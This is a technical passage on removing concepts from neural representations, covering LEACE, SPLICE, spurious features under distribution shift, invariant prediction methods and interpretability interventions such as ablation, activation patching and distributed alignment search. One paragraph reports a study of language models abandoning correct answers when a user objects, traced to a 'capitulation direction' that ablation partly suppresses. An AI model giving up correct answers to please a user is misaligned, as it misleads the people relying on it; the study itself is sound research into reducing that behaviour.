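They first called this method SPLICE and renamed it SPLINCE in the published version. To write the solution for a single numerical or two-valued target, let $s=W\,\mathrm{Cov}(z,y)$ be the whitened covariance with the target, and let $q=s-\Pi s$ be the part of it that LEACE keeps. Then

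$$r_{\text{SPLICE}}(z)=r_{\text{LEACE}}(z)+W^{+}\Pi s\;\frac{\langle q,\;W(z-\mu)\rangle}{\langle q,q\rangle}.$$

The added term restores the lost covariance and scales with the coordinate along $q$, which LEACE does not change. The formula requires $q\neq0$, and no solution exists if the target covaries with the representation only along directions that must be removed.

Take a whitened two-dimensional representation with mean zero, so that $W$ is the identity. Suppose $c$ covaries with it along $(1,0)$ and $y$ along $(0.8,0.6)$. Then $\Pi s=(0.8,0)$ and $q=(0,0.6)$, and the two maps are

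$$P_{\text{LEACE}}=\begin{pmatrix}0&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix},\qquad P_{\text{SPLICE}}=\begin{pmatrix}0&1.333\\0&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

LEACE sends the target's direction $(0.8,0.6)$ to $(0,0.6)$, while SPLICE returns $(0.8,0.6)$ unchanged. Both maps send $(1,0)$ to zero, as they must.

SPLICE's first output coordinate contains no information beyond the second, even though SPLICE appears to preserve the part of the target that lay along the deleted direction. For another representation, $(2,0.3)$, LEACE gives $(0,0.3)$ and SPLICE gives $(0.4,0.3)$. Neither result depends on the original first coordinate, because LEACE sets it to zero and SPLICE replaces it with 1.333 times the second. This scaled copy also makes the edit larger, with a mean squared change of 2.78 compared with 1 for LEACE.

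### Why maps with the same kernel give the same predictions

Holstege and colleagues proved a general version of this. If two projections have the same kernel, and we fit a new linear classifier to the output of each without regularisation (a penalty on large weights), the two classifiers make identical predictions.

The proof is short. Let $P_1$ and $P_2$ be the projections. The difference $z-P_1z$ lies in the kernel of $P_1$, and hence in the kernel of $P_2$, so

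$$P_2z=P_2P_1z .$$

A readout with weights $w$ after the second projection therefore gives the score

$$\langle w,P_2z\rangle=\langle w,P_2P_1z\rangle=\langle P_2^{\top}w,\;P_1z\rangle,$$

which a readout with weights $P_2^{\top}w$ gives after the first. The argument also works in the opposite direction, and the readout's constant absorbs any fixed offset. Exactly the same scoring functions are thus available after both projections. Without a penalty, the training loss depends only on the scores, so both fits have the same minimum and, if the best scoring function is unique, the same predictions for every input. This includes inputs from a new environment.

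In the worked example, a readout with weights $(\alpha,\beta)$ after SPLICE gives the same scores as one with weights $(0,\,1.333\alpha+\beta)$ after LEACE. The target coordinate, along $(0.8,0.6)$, had variance 1 before removal. SPLICE preserves its covariance with $y$ but raises its variance to 2.78, so its correlation with $y$ falls to 60% of the original value. The correlation between $y$ and the one coordinate left by LEACE has the same magnitude. SPLICE therefore restores the covariance without restoring any information about $y$, and a least-squares fit to either output explains 36% as much of the variance in $y$ as a fit before removal.

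For a two-valued property, mean projection, SAL, LEACE and SPLICE all have the same kernel, the line through $\delta$. Any difference between them after refitting a linear classifier must come from regularisation, incomplete training or a fit without a unique solution. For example, logistic regression has no finite optimum when the training data are linearly separable, so the result depends on when training stops. INLP is an exception because it usually removes more than this line.

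### When the surviving coordinates do matter

A penalty on the weights breaks the equivalence, because the same scoring function can require larger weights after one projection than after another. In the worked example, the smallest weights that produce a given score after SPLICE have a squared length 36% as large as after LEACE. Refitting with squared error plus a penalty equal to the squared length of the weights shrinks the coefficient on the surviving coordinate to 50% of its unpenalised value after LEACE, but only to 74% after SPLICE. With one coordinate, this makes the scores smaller without changing their order, but with many it also changes the coordinates' relative weights and can change predictions. SPLICE in effect weakens the penalty's effect on the surviving part of the target, which may help if that part is reliable.

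The difference is larger when we cannot refit the readout at all. Suppose the original readout weights and an input's representation are both $(0.8,0.6)$, which gives a score of 1. The score is still 1 after SPLICE but falls to 0.36 after LEACE, so a classifier with a fixed threshold of 0.5 would label the input differently after the two methods. Shao and colleagues warn that, with their method and others, using the projected representation without retraining the classifier can hurt performance.

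Belrose and colleagues removed part-of-speech information before every layer of frozen language models, using either LEACE or SAL at full rank. In the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA, text-prediction loss rose from 0.69 bits per byte to 1.73 with LEACE and 3.24 with SAL. Deleting the same number of random directions had no measurable effect. For a given set of representations, the two methods delete the same directions, so most of the extra damage from SAL presumably came from its effect on the remaining ones. SAL also lacked LEACE's constant term, which may account for some of the gap. Belrose and colleagues conclude that using SAL alone would have led them to overestimate how much the model depends on parts of speech.

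### Limits of the guarantee

The guarantee covers only linear predictors. After Ravfogel and colleagues reduced a linear classifier's accuracy on gender to 49.3%, a small neural network still predicted gender with 85.0% accuracy. Later layers of a network are also nonlinear, so a property that is linearly undetectable at one layer may become linearly detectable at the next. Belrose and colleagues therefore apply LEACE at every layer in turn, a procedure they call concept scrubbing. They fit each layer's map only after editing the earlier layers' representations, because each edit changes what later layers compute.

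The covariance is also exactly zero only for the examples used to estimate it. Aimoldin, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting a Shift Is Not Enough*, worked out how much survives in new data. In their model, $N$ pairs of measurements each give a noisy estimate of $\delta$, with independent noise of variance $\sigma^2$ in every coordinate. The average share of the squared separation that remains, relative to the spread of the edited data, is

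$$(d-1)\,\mathbb E\!\left[\frac{1}{d+2J}\right]\approx\frac{d}{d+\kappa},\qquad \kappa=\frac{N\|\delta\|^2}{\sigma^2},$$

where $J$ is a Poisson variable with mean $\kappa/2$. Mean projection, SAL and LEACE all have this same residual for a two-valued property, and no linear map that deletes a single direction has a better worst case. With 64 dimensions and $\|\delta\|^2=\sigma^2$, it takes 63 pairs to remove half of the separation and 190 to remove three quarters.

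Removing the difference between the groups takes much more data than detecting it. With 256 dimensions and $\kappa=128$, a standard test detects it with probability 0.999, yet deleting the estimated direction leaves about two thirds of the separation. At a signal-to-noise ratio of one per pair, deleting a direction estimated from the 64 birds that Fel and colleagues photographed on two backgrounds would leave about 86% of the separation in a 384-dimensional representation. Their results were much better than that, presumably because changing only the background gives a much higher signal-to-noise ratio.

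More measurements do not help if they repeat the same source of noise. Aimoldin and colleagues tested their formula on brain activity recordings from 100 people who slept wearing a clinical device and a headband at the same time. Even 128 segments from one person left about 70% of the difference between the devices in new people, whereas adding people kept reducing it.

A subtler problem arises when the property and the target are correlated. Suppose the representation is simply $(y,c)$, with $y=\pm1$ for the bird and $c=\pm1$ for the background, and the two match in 95% of images. The difference in means between water and land images is $(1.8,2)$, and every linear score that survives its deletion is a multiple of

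$$y-0.9c .$$

| | Land background | Water background |
|---|---|---|
| Landbird | $-0.1$ | $-1.9$ |
| Waterbird | $1.9$ | $0.1$ |

The average score is zero over all water images and over all land images, so the guarantee holds. But among waterbirds, the score still separates the two backgrounds perfectly. The common combinations are now the closest to the decision boundary, so a little noise would misclassify many of them.

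Ravfogel and colleagues warned that guarding a dataset as a whole can leave a subgroup unguarded, such as the nurses in a set of biographies. Later, He and colleagues proved that the conflict between guarding the whole and guarding its subgroups is unavoidable. The total covariance with $c$ is the average covariance within the target classes plus a term proportional to the difference between the class means and to the association between $y$ and $c$. If the total is zero and the second term isn't, some covariance within the classes must remain to cancel that term. This also applies to SPLICE, because the method is designed to preserve the difference between the classes.

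Their main test used chest X-rays, with a collapsed lung as the target and a chest tube, a common treatment for it, as the unwanted property. After LEACE, the tube remained detectable among patients with the same diagnosis. He and colleagues instead propose deleting the covariance within each class, which requires removing at most two directions when both variables are binary. In the bird example, this removes exactly the direction $(0,1)$ and leaves $y$ intact. However, a probe can then predict the background again across the whole dataset, because the type of bird predicts it.

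The zero averages in the table also depend on the 95-to-5 skew. If we apply the same map, without refitting, to a balanced test set in which bird and background are independent, the score $y-0.9c$ averages $-0.9$ over water images and $+0.9$ over land images. A linear probe can then detect the background again.

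## Mathematical analysis: when removal helps or hurts under shift

Whether removing the background direction helps depends on how often the background fails to predict the type of bird in new data. It also depends on finding the right direction, which may not be possible from the training labels alone.

### The break-even point for deletion

Suppose a representation has a core coordinate $z_1$ and a spurious coordinate $z_2$:

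$$z_1=y+n_1,\qquad z_2=s\,y+n_2 .$$

The target $y$ is $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability, and the noise terms are independent and normal, with variances 1 and 0.25. In the training data, $s=1$. If the relation reverses, $s=-1$.

The best classifier for the training data weights each coordinate by its signal divided by its noise variance, so the weights are 1 and 4. Its score is

$$z_1+4z_2=(1+4s)\,y+n_1+4n_2 ,$$

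where the noise has variance $1+16\times0.25=5$. The accuracy is therefore $\Phi\big((1+4s)/\sqrt5\big)$, which is 98.7% in training and 9.0% after a reversal. Without $z_2$, accuracy is $\Phi(1)=84.1\%$ in both cases. If the relation reverses in a share $p$ of deployment cases, deletion pays when

$$p>\frac{98.7-84.1}{98.7-9.0}\approx 16\%.$$

The relation can also weaken without reversing, in which case deletion helps once $s$ falls below 0.31. At $s=0$, where $z_2$ is pure noise, the original classifier scores only 67.3%.

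Reducing the weight on $z_2$ can be better than either keeping or deleting it. At the break-even point, keeping and deleting it both give 84.1%, but a classifier with weights 1 and 0.7 gives 89.1%. In this model, some small positive weight beats deletion whenever $p$ is below one half, but choosing that weight requires an estimate of $p$. Deletion gives 84.1% for every $p$, and no other linear classifier does as well in the worse of the two cases.

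Reversing the correlation is a demanding test, but *Spawrious* (2023), an image-classification benchmark, uses it to measure harmful reliance on spurious features. The paper also notes that such features are not always harmful and that people use context too. *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (2025) measures reliance on spurious features without reversed data. It replaces the core feature with an independent draw and computes the covariance that remains between the model's output and the label. In the toy model, the least-squares readout has a covariance of 5/6 with $y$, and 2/3 remains after the replacement, so four fifths of the covariance comes from the spurious coordinate.

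How much the spurious coordinate can reduce accuracy depends on the noise. If we swap the two variances, the best weights become 4 for the core coordinate and 1 for the spurious one. The classifier still scores 98.7% in training, but after a reversal it now scores 91.0%, compared with 97.7% if we delete the spurious coordinate. The break-even point hardly changes (it is now 13%), but keeping the spurious coordinate lowers accuracy by at most about 7 percentage points instead of 75. In a similar linear model, *Freeze then Train* (2022) finds that ordinary training is guaranteed to learn good enough features for a new readout only when the core noise is smaller than the spurious noise.

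### Why removal can hurt even without a shift

In the toy model, deletion costs accuracy on the training distribution because $z_2$ contains information about $y$ that $z_1$ lacks. Khani and Liang (2020), in *Removing Spurious Features can Hurt Accuracy and Affect Groups Disproportionately*, showed that removal can hurt even when the spurious feature adds no information. In their model, a vector $z$ of $d$ core features determines both the target and the spurious feature $c$ exactly:

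$$y=\langle\theta,z\rangle,\qquad c=\langle\beta,z\rangle .$$

There are fewer training examples than features, so many weight vectors fit the data perfectly. Khani and Liang assume that training picks the shortest one, as gradient descent does in some linear models. They compare a full model, which receives $z$ and $c$, with a core model, which receives only $z$.

Take $\theta=(2,2)$, $\beta=(1,\alpha)$ and a single training example, $z=(1,0)$, for which $y=2$ and $c=1$. The core model learns the weights $(2,0)$. The full model can fit the example with a smaller weight vector by putting 1 on the first core feature and 1 on $c$. Since $c=z_1+\alpha z_2$, it then predicts $2z_1+\alpha z_2$. The correct weight on $z_2$ is 2. If $\alpha=1.5$, the full model's weight is off by 0.5 and the core model's by 2, so removing $c$ hurts. If $\alpha=-1$, the full model's weight is off by 3, so removing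 $c$ helps.

For the general case, let $\Pi$ be the orthogonal projection onto the span of the training inputs, and let $\theta_\perp=(I-\Pi)\theta$ and $\beta_\perp=(I-\Pi)\beta$ be the parts about which the training data contain no information. The full model gives $c$ the weight

$$w=\frac{\langle\theta,\Pi\beta\rangle}{1+\langle\beta,\Pi\beta\rangle}.$$

On a test input, the core model's error is $\langle\theta_\perp,z\rangle$ and the full model's is $\langle\theta_\perp-w\beta_\perp,z\rangle$. With $\Sigma=\mathbb E[zz^\top]$ for the test data, comparing the mean squares shows that removal increases the error exactly when

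$$w^2\,\beta_\perp^\top\Sigma\beta_\perp<2w\,\beta_\perp^\top\Sigma\theta_\perp .$$

The spurious feature therefore helps if its relation to the target has the same sign in the unseen directions as in the seen ones and $w$ is not too large.

The matrix $\Sigma$ differs between groups, so the same removal can help one group and hurt another. Add a third feature, with $\theta=(2,2,2)$, $\beta=(1,2,-2)$ and the single training example $(1,0,0)$. The core model's weights are $(2,0,0)$, and the full model's effective weights are $(2,2,-2)$. Removal hurts groups that vary mostly along the second feature and helps those that vary mostly along the third. (The paper's text has these two groups the wrong way round, but its general formula gives this result.)

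Balancing the data does not guarantee that removal reduces the error. Khani and Liang proved that no condition on the values of $y$ and $c$ alone can guarantee this, unless $y$ is proportional to $c$. Removing one spurious feature can also increase reliance on another. In one of their examples, the weight on the remaining feature rises from 2/3 to 1.

They then trained small neural networks, each on 1,000 labelled images. To remove the spurious feature, they left the pixels unchanged and withheld an extra input that gave the feature's value. In one task, the target was whether a celebrity wore lipstick, and the spurious feature was whether the celebrity wore earrings.

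| Group | Share of images | Accuracy with earrings input | Accuracy without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 52.0% | 85.4% | 82.0% |
| Earrings only | 3.4% | 33.3% | 59.1% |
| Lipstick only | 28.8% | 79.6% | 85.2% |
| Both | 15.8% | 95.0% | 84.1% |
| All | 100% | 83.5% | 82.5% |

Removal lowered average accuracy by one percentage point but raised worst-group accuracy by almost 26 points. The paper's title is correct about accuracy on data like the training set, but these results support removal for a deployment where people often wear earrings without lipstick.

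Another task used pairs of handwritten digits. The left digit was the target, and the right digit matched it 90% of the time. Removing the right digit's label lowered accuracy from 96.6% to 94.8% on matching pairs and raised it from 53.4% to 64.1% on differing pairs. If these group accuracies stay fixed, removal raises overall accuracy when more than about 14% of pairs differ, which happens to be close to the toy model's 16%. In a third task, detecting toxic comments, removing identity terms reduced accuracy by 40 points on toxic comments containing the word "gay" and increased it by 19 points on non-toxic ones.

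The drop in average accuracy comes partly from having little data. In the digit task, the gap between the models shrank as the training set grew, as the theory predicts, because more examples leave fewer directions unseen. Khani and Liang also used the full model to label 50,000 unlabelled images and trained a core model on those labels as well. On the lipstick task, this brought overall accuracy back to 83.2% and kept accuracy at 58.7% for people wearing earrings but no lipstick.

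### Using several environments to find stable predictors

So far we have known which feature was spurious. With data from several environments, one can instead look for predictors whose relation to the target stays the same. Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015), in *Causal inference using invariant prediction*, introduced a method called invariant causal prediction:

1. For every subset of the variables, regress the target on that subset and test whether the coefficients and the distribution of the errors are the same in all environments.
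2. Return only the variables that appear in every subset that passes.

Suppose $x_1$ causes $y$, and $y$ causes $x_2$, with $y=x_1+\text{noise}$ and $x_2=y+\text{noise}$. Both noise terms have variance 1, but the variance of $x_1$ is 1 in one environment and 3 in the other. Regressing $y$ on $x_1$ gives a slope of 1 and an error variance of 1 in both environments, so $x_1$ alone passes. Regressing $y$ on $x_2$ gives slopes of 2/3 and 4/5, so $x_2$ alone fails. The empty set also fails, because the variance of $y$ changes from 2 to 4. Regressing $y$ on both variables gives two slopes of 1/2 in each environment, so the pair passes. The only variable in both passing subsets is $x_1$, the cause of $y$.

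If each test wrongly rejects a true hypothesis with probability at most $\alpha$, then the method returns no false causes with probability at least $1-\alpha$. This is because the true set of causes passes its test with that probability, and the intersection of all passing subsets is then contained in the true set. The result may be empty, and normally is when there is only one environment. The guarantee also requires that the environments do not directly affect the target.

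This method can't solve the sign-reversal example. Since $y$ has the same distribution in both environments, the empty set passes and the method returns nothing. If waterbirds were more common in one environment, the empty set would fail, but so would $z_1$, because the probability of a waterbird given $z_1$ would also change. The method suits variables that cause the target, but here the type of bird determines the coordinates. It also selects individual variables rather than directions, and a representation with 384 entries has $2^{384}$ subsets to test.

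Rothenhäusler, Meinshausen and colleagues (2018), in *Anchor regression*, replaced this all-or-nothing selection with a penalty. Let $r=y-\langle b,z\rangle$ be the prediction error and $P_Ar$ its best linear prediction from a variable $A$, called the anchor, which comes from outside the system. If $A$ identifies the environment, $P_Ar$ is the average error in each environment. Anchor regression chooses $b$ to minimise

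$$\mathbb E\big[(r-P_Ar)^2\big]+\gamma\,\mathbb E\big[(P_Ar)^2\big].$$

Setting $\gamma=1$ gives ordinary least squares, and larger values penalise differences in average error between environments. In a linear causal model, this objective equals the worst mean squared error over all shifts, up to a size proportional to $\sqrt\gamma$, in the directions in which $A$ moves the data.

In one of their examples, $A$ is $+1$ or $-1$, a hidden factor $H$ affects both predictor and target, and

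$$x=A+H+\text{noise},\qquad y=x+2H+\text{noise},$$

where $H$ and the noise terms have variance 1. The causal coefficient is 1, and minimising the objective gives $b=(4+\gamma)/(2+\gamma)$. The table gives the mean squared error when a constant shift in $x$ replaces $A$.

| Method | Coefficient | No shift | Shift of 1.8 | Shift of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least squares ($\gamma=1$) | 1.67 | 3.22 | 4.66 | 14.33 |
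| Anchor regression ($\gamma=5$) | 1.29 | 4.02 | 4.28 | 6.06 |
| Causal coefficient ($\gamma\to\infty$) | 1.00 | 5.00 | 5.00 | 5.00 |

The causal coefficient is completely stable when $x$ shifts, but it is the best choice only when the shift is large. When the hidden factor shifts instead, the causal coefficient does worse than least squares at every shift size that Rothenhäusler and colleagues plotted, so stability under one kind of shift does not make a predictor reliable under another.

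Anchor regression doesn't detect the sign reversal either. When the classes are equally common, every coordinate has mean zero in both environments, so the penalty is zero for any $b$ and the method reduces to least squares on the pooled data. The reversal changes the covariance between $z_2$ and $y$ but not the mean of either.

A more recent method uses this covariance. Berarducci, Lembo and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Regularization for Robust Prediction*, compare $G_e=\mathbb E[zz^\top]$ and $g_e=\mathbb E[zy]$ in two environments. Their most robust predictor solves $(G_1-G_2)\,b=g_1-g_2$. In the toy model, the relation does not even have to reverse. With $s=1$ in one environment and $s=0.5$ in the other, the equation is

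$$\begin{pmatrix}0&0.5\\0.5&0.75\end{pmatrix}b=\begin{pmatrix}0\\0.5\end{pmatrix},$$

and its solution is $b=(1,0)$, which ignores the spurious coordinate. Least squares on the pooled data would give $z_2$ 2.4 times as much weight as $z_1$.

Berarducci and colleagues tested a less extreme version on gene activity in human cells, predicting one gene from nine others. They used two training environments and 417 new ones, each with a different genetic intervention. With more than 12,000 training cells, least squares had lower error in about 75% of the new environments, usually by a small margin, while the robust method was better by a larger margin in a few. With only 100 cells per training environment, the robust method had lower error in 77%. According to them, least squares did better with the full data because many of the new environments resembled the training data. As in the toy model,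 protecting against a shift increases error when the shift doesn't occur.

### Recovering the core subspace

Wang, Si and colleagues (2022), in *Provable Domain Generalization via Invariant-Feature Subspace Recovery*, look for stable directions directly. They assume that the representation in environment $e$ is a linear mixture of core and spurious features,

$$z=A\,z_{\text{core}}+B\,z_{\text{spur}},\qquad z_{\text{core}}\sim\mathcal N(y\mu,\sigma^2I),\qquad z_{\text{spur}}\sim\mathcal N(y\mu_e,\sigma_e^2I),$$

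where the combined matrix $[A,B]$ is invertible. Only $\mu_e$ and $\sigma_e$ may change between environments. The spurious features have $d_s$ dimensions.

Their first algorithm, ISR-Mean, has four steps:

1. In each environment, compute the mean representation of one class, for example waterbirds. The mean is $A\mu+B\mu_e$.
2. Apply principal component analysis to these means, which finds the directions in which they differ. The core part is the same in every mean, so all differences lie in the span of $B$.
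3. Delete the directions with nonzero variance.
4. Fit a linear classifier to what remains.

In the toy model, the waterbird means are $(1,1)$ and $(1,-1)$. Their difference is $(0,2)$, so ISR-Mean removes only $z_2$. ISR-Mean succeeds where anchor regression fails because it takes the means within a class.

A set of $E$ means has at most $E-1$ independent differences, so ISR-Mean needs at least $d_s+1$ environments, and the spurious means must differ in every spurious direction. With fewer environments, ISR-Mean leaves some spurious directions in place. *Invariant-Feature Subspace Recovery* (Wang and Balasubramaniam, 2023) reduces the requirement for $k$ classes to roughly $d_s/k+1$ by using the means of all classes. With 20 spurious dimensions and ten classes, three environments are enough instead of 21.

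The second algorithm, ISR-Cov, compares covariances within a class. The difference between two environments is

$$\Sigma_1-\Sigma_2=(\sigma_1^2-\sigma_2^2)\,BB^\top ,$$

which reveals the whole span of $B$ at once, however many dimensions it has. Two environments are enough, provided the spurious noise variance differs between them. In the toy model it is 0.25 in both, so ISR-Cov finds nothing. Both guarantees assume unlimited data in each environment.

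Wang and colleagues also applied the algorithms to the final representations of trained networks, where the assumptions hold only approximately. They used the spurious attribute itself as the environment label, so on Waterbirds, ISR-Mean removes the difference between the mean representations of one type of bird on water and on land. Worst-group accuracy for a normally trained ResNet-50 rose from 62.9% to 76.1% with ISR-Mean and 82.5% with ISR-Cov. On CelebA, it rose from 46.4% to 55.4% with ISR-Mean and 79.7% with ISR-Cov, although ISR-Cov lowered average accuracy from 95.1% to 90.1%. For networks already trained to do well on the worst group of Waterbirds, neither algorithm changed the result by more than half a point.

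ISR-Cov was not consistently better than ISR-Mean. On Waterbirds with representations from CLIP, a model trained on images and captions, an ordinary readout had a worst-group accuracy of 53.0%. ISR-Mean raised it to 71.8%, and ISR-Cov only to 55.8%. This suggests that how well each assumption fits depends on the network and is hard to know in advance.

| Method | Form of the model | What must stay the same | What must differ between environments |
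|---|---|---|---|
| Invariant causal prediction | Linear in its main version | The target's distribution given its causes | The other variables, enough to rule out wrong subsets |
| Anchor regression | Linear causal model | The equations and the noise | Averages, in the directions of future shifts |
| Method of Berarducci and colleagues | Linear predictor, any data | Future second moments stay within bounds set by the training environments | Second moments |
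| ISR-Mean | Linear mixture, normal noise | Core class means | Spurious class means, in every spurious direction |
| ISR-Cov | Linear mixture, normal noise | Core noise variance | Spurious noise variance |

### Why one environment with perfect correlation is not enough

All of these methods need at least two environments. If the target and the spurious feature always match in the only environment available, we cannot tell from the labels which coordinate is core.

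Return to the toy model with $s=1$ throughout training. Suppose that in world A the core coordinate is $z_1$ and the relation of $z_2$ to $y$ will reverse, while in world B it is the other way round. The training data have exactly the same distribution in both worlds, so any method that uses only these data must make the same choice in both. The accuracies after the reversal are:

| Choice | World A ($z_1$ is core) | World B ($z_2$ is core) |
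|---|---|---|
| Keep both coordinates | 9.0% | 91.0% |
| Delete $z_2$ | 84.1% | 15.9% |
| Delete $z_1$ | 2.3% | 97.7% |

Each row adds up to 100%, as it would for any classifier, linear or not. After the reversal, waterbirds in world A have the same distribution of representations as landbirds in world B, so every correct answer in one world is a mistake in the other. Without outside information, no method can guarantee more than 50% accuracy in both. More training images would not help, nor would background labels, because those labels are identical to the bird labels.

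When the correlation is imperfect, the exceptions are informative, but one still needs a way to identify them. Lin, Tan and colleagues (2022) proved in *ZIN* that learning invariant features from mixed data without environment labels is impossible in general unless one adds assumptions or other information.

One can assume that core and spurious features occupy perpendicular subspaces. *Removing Spurious Concepts from Neural Network Representations via Joint Subspace Estimation* (Holstege, Wouters and colleagues, 2024) fits one classifier for the target and another for the spurious feature, and requires their weight vectors to be perpendicular. This mixes the two directions less when some images break the correlation between the target and the spurious feature. If no images break it, the two sets of labels are identical, and swapping the weight vectors leaves the loss unchanged. The method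 could then find two perpendicular directions without identifying which one to delete.

A pair of images showing the same bird on different backgrounds would distinguish world A from world B because, apart from noise, their representations would differ only in $z_2$ in world A and only in $z_1$ in world B. Fel and colleagues provide such pairs for 64 birds.

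## Intervention experiments: finding the directions a network uses

Comparing photographs of the same bird on two backgrounds can show which direction represents the background, but not whether a trained classifier relies on that direction. To test this, researchers change the coordinate along the direction while the network is running and measure how the output changes.

### Ablation, interchange and gradients

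Let $M(z)$ be the output of interest, computed by all the layers that follow the representation $z$. It is often a difference between two scores, such as the score for "waterbird" minus the score for "landbird". The effect of ablating a direction $v$ on one input is

$$M\big(z-\langle z,v\rangle v\big)-M(z).$$

Experimenters usually report the average over many inputs, or the share of inputs for which the answer changes.

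Aamir and Bin Adil (2026), in *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing*, used ablation to study why language models abandon correct answers when a user objects. For each question, they took the difference between the model's representations when it gave in and when it held firm, then averaged these differences. Projecting the resulting direction out of every layer of Qwen2.5-7B lowered the rate of switching to a wrong answer by 4.8 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.2 to 8.3), about a quarter of the original rate. In Llama-3.1-8B, where the direction barely passed their test of decodability, ablation had no detectable effect. As a control, they ablated a direction in a smaller Qwen model, where it had failed the test. The rate fell by 2.1 points, with an interval from a fall of 5.9 to a rise of 2.1. That interval includes both no effect and an effect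 as large as the one in the 7B model.

Ablation shows what happens without a coordinate, but not what the network would do with a different value. An interchange intervention tests this with two inputs, a source $A$ and a base $B$:

1. Run the network on the source and store its representation $z_A$.
2. Run the network on the base up to the same layer, which gives $z_B$.
3. Replace $z_B$ with
$$\hat z=z_B+\big(\langle z_A,v\rangle-\langle z_B,v\rangle\big)\,v .$$
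4. Run the remaining layers on $\hat z$ and compare the output with the one for the unchanged base.

For example, take $v=(0.6,0.8)$, $z_B=(2,1)$ and $z_A=(0,5)$. The coordinate along $v$ is 2 for the base and 4 for the source, so $\hat z=(2,1)+2v=(3.2,2.6)$. Everything perpendicular to $v$ still comes from the base. If the base is a picture of a landbird on land, the source is a picture with water, and the network uses $v$ for the background, this change should push the score towards "waterbird".

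The same procedure works for whole components, such as a layer or an attention head, where it is usually called activation patching. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) gives the example of a model completing a sentence about where the Colosseum is. If replacing one component's activation with its activation from a sentence about the Eiffel Tower changes the answer from Rome to Paris, that component probably matters for recalling locations.

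Testing thousands of candidates this way is slow, because each needs its own run. A gradient gives a cheaper approximation. If $\nabla M(z)$ is the vector of slopes of the output with respect to each entry of $z$, then

$$\text{ablation effect}\approx-\langle z,v\rangle\,\langle\nabla M(z),v\rangle,$$
$$\text{interchange effect}\approx\big(\langle z_A,v\rangle-\langle z_B,v\rangle\big)\,\langle\nabla M(z_B),v\rangle .$$

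One backward pass through the network computes the slopes for every direction. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) recommends shortlisting candidates with this approximation, known as attribution patching, then checking them with exact interventions. Both formulas are exact for a linear readout, but in deeper layers they can miss an effect completely, because the slope through an inactive unit is zero even if the interchange would activate it.

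Even an exactly measured effect can depend on the state of the rest of the network. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (2026) shows that the standard patching effect of a component includes its interactions with other components. These interactions grow with the distance between the original and the patched activation and are negligible when the network is nearly linear between the two. A component that matters only in combination with another can therefore appear unimportant when patched alone.

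### Learning a direction from interchanges

So far we have assumed that a candidate direction is available. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) introduced distributed alignment search (DAS), which learns one by optimising the result of interchanges. For each pair of inputs, the experimenter specifies the output the network should give if the base had the source's value of some property. DAS starts from a random direction, performs the interchanges, and adjusts the direction by gradient descent to make the specified outputs more likely. The network's own weights stay fixed. For a property that needs $k$ dimensions, the intervention is

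$$\hat z=z_B+VV^{\top}(z_A-z_B),$$

where the $k$ columns of $V$ are perpendicular and have length one. The usual measure of success is interchange accuracy, the share of new pairs for which the network gives the specified output.

In its first two experiments, DAS found subspaces that perfectly matched the intended variables, which were whether two items are equal and whether one word entails another. But the entailment subspace could be decomposed further into representations of the individual words. A subspace can therefore have perfect interchange accuracy even when the experimenter's variable is not the simplest description of what it contains.

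A version called Boundless DAS, from *Interpretability at Scale* (2023), also learns how many dimensions to swap, but it does not always find a subspace that works. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) used Boundless DAS to look for the carried digit in column arithmetic. The learned subspaces took up about half of the 4,096 dimensions, yet swapping them produced the right answer for only 1.6% of new pairs in one version of the model and 12.5% in another.

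The opposite risk is that optimisation will force the desired output through a mechanism the network doesn't normally use. For every intervention, *Causal Drawbridges* (2026) therefore trains a control on the same sentence pairs with the labels flipped.

### Why least squares can find an unused direction

DAS gives a standard for judging ordinary probes. In two models, Emneby and colleagues compared it with a least-squares probe and a ridge regression probe for the same quantity. Ridge regression adds a penalty of $\lambda$ times the squared length of the weights.

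The first was a four-layer transformer trained on sequences from a process with three hidden states. To predict the next symbol well, it has to track the probability of each state given the symbols so far. These three probabilities can be calculated exactly, and so can the correct prediction for any values of them. Emneby and colleagues fitted the probes to every possible sequence of one to eight symbols, so there was no sampling error.

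The second was the language model Llama-2-7B, which received 8,000 prompts of the form "[name] was born in 19". The probes predicted the person's birth year from the layer 8 representation at the end of the name. The experiment tested a direction by replacing one person's coordinate along it with another's and checking whether the model's predicted decade moved to the second person's. The intervention loss is the mean squared distance, in decades, between the new prediction and the second person's decade.

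| Direction in Llama-2-7B | Probe loss | Intervention loss | Variance along direction | Angle to DAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least squares | 0.067 | 13.7 | 0.021 | 84.7° |
| Ridge | 0.251 | 7.1 | 3.83 | 26.3° |
| DAS | 0.689 | 6.4 | 8.28 | 0° |

The least-squares probe predicted birth years best on the data used to fit it, but its intervention loss was 13.7, the same as with no intervention. Ridge and DAS roughly halved the loss. The typical error with DAS was still about 2.5 decades, compared with 3.7 without intervention, so a single direction gives only partial control over the answer.

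The small transformer gave a sharper contrast. The intervention loss was 0.214 for least squares, 0.0020 for ridge and 0.0019 for DAS.

To see why least squares fails, we can write the probe's weights in terms of principal components, which are perpendicular directions whose coordinates are uncorrelated. The weight on component $i$ is

$$w_i=\frac{\mathrm{cov}_i}{\sigma_i^2+\lambda/n},$$

where $\mathrm{cov}_i$ is the covariance between that coordinate and the target in the data, $\sigma_i^2$ is the coordinate's variance, and $n$ is the number of examples. Least squares is the case $\lambda=0$. Even a component with no real relation to the target has a small covariance with it by chance, typically about $\sigma_i\sigma_f/\sqrt n$, where $\sigma_f$ is the target's standard deviation. Dividing by $\sigma_i^2$ gives a weight of about

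$$\frac{\sigma_f}{\sigma_i\sqrt n},$$

which grows without limit as the variance shrinks. The penalty prevents this because the denominator can't fall below $\lambda/n$.

Suppose there are 8,000 examples, the target has variance 1, and $\lambda$ is 10,000, the value Emneby and colleagues selected for Llama. The two components below are invented.

| Component | Variance | Covariance with target | Least-squares weight | Ridge weight |
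|---|---|---|---|---|
| Related to the target | 4 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.19 |
| Unrelated, almost constant | 0.0001 | 0.00011 | 1.1 | 0.00009 |

With least squares, the unrelated component receives more than four times the weight of the related one. With ridge, it receives almost none.

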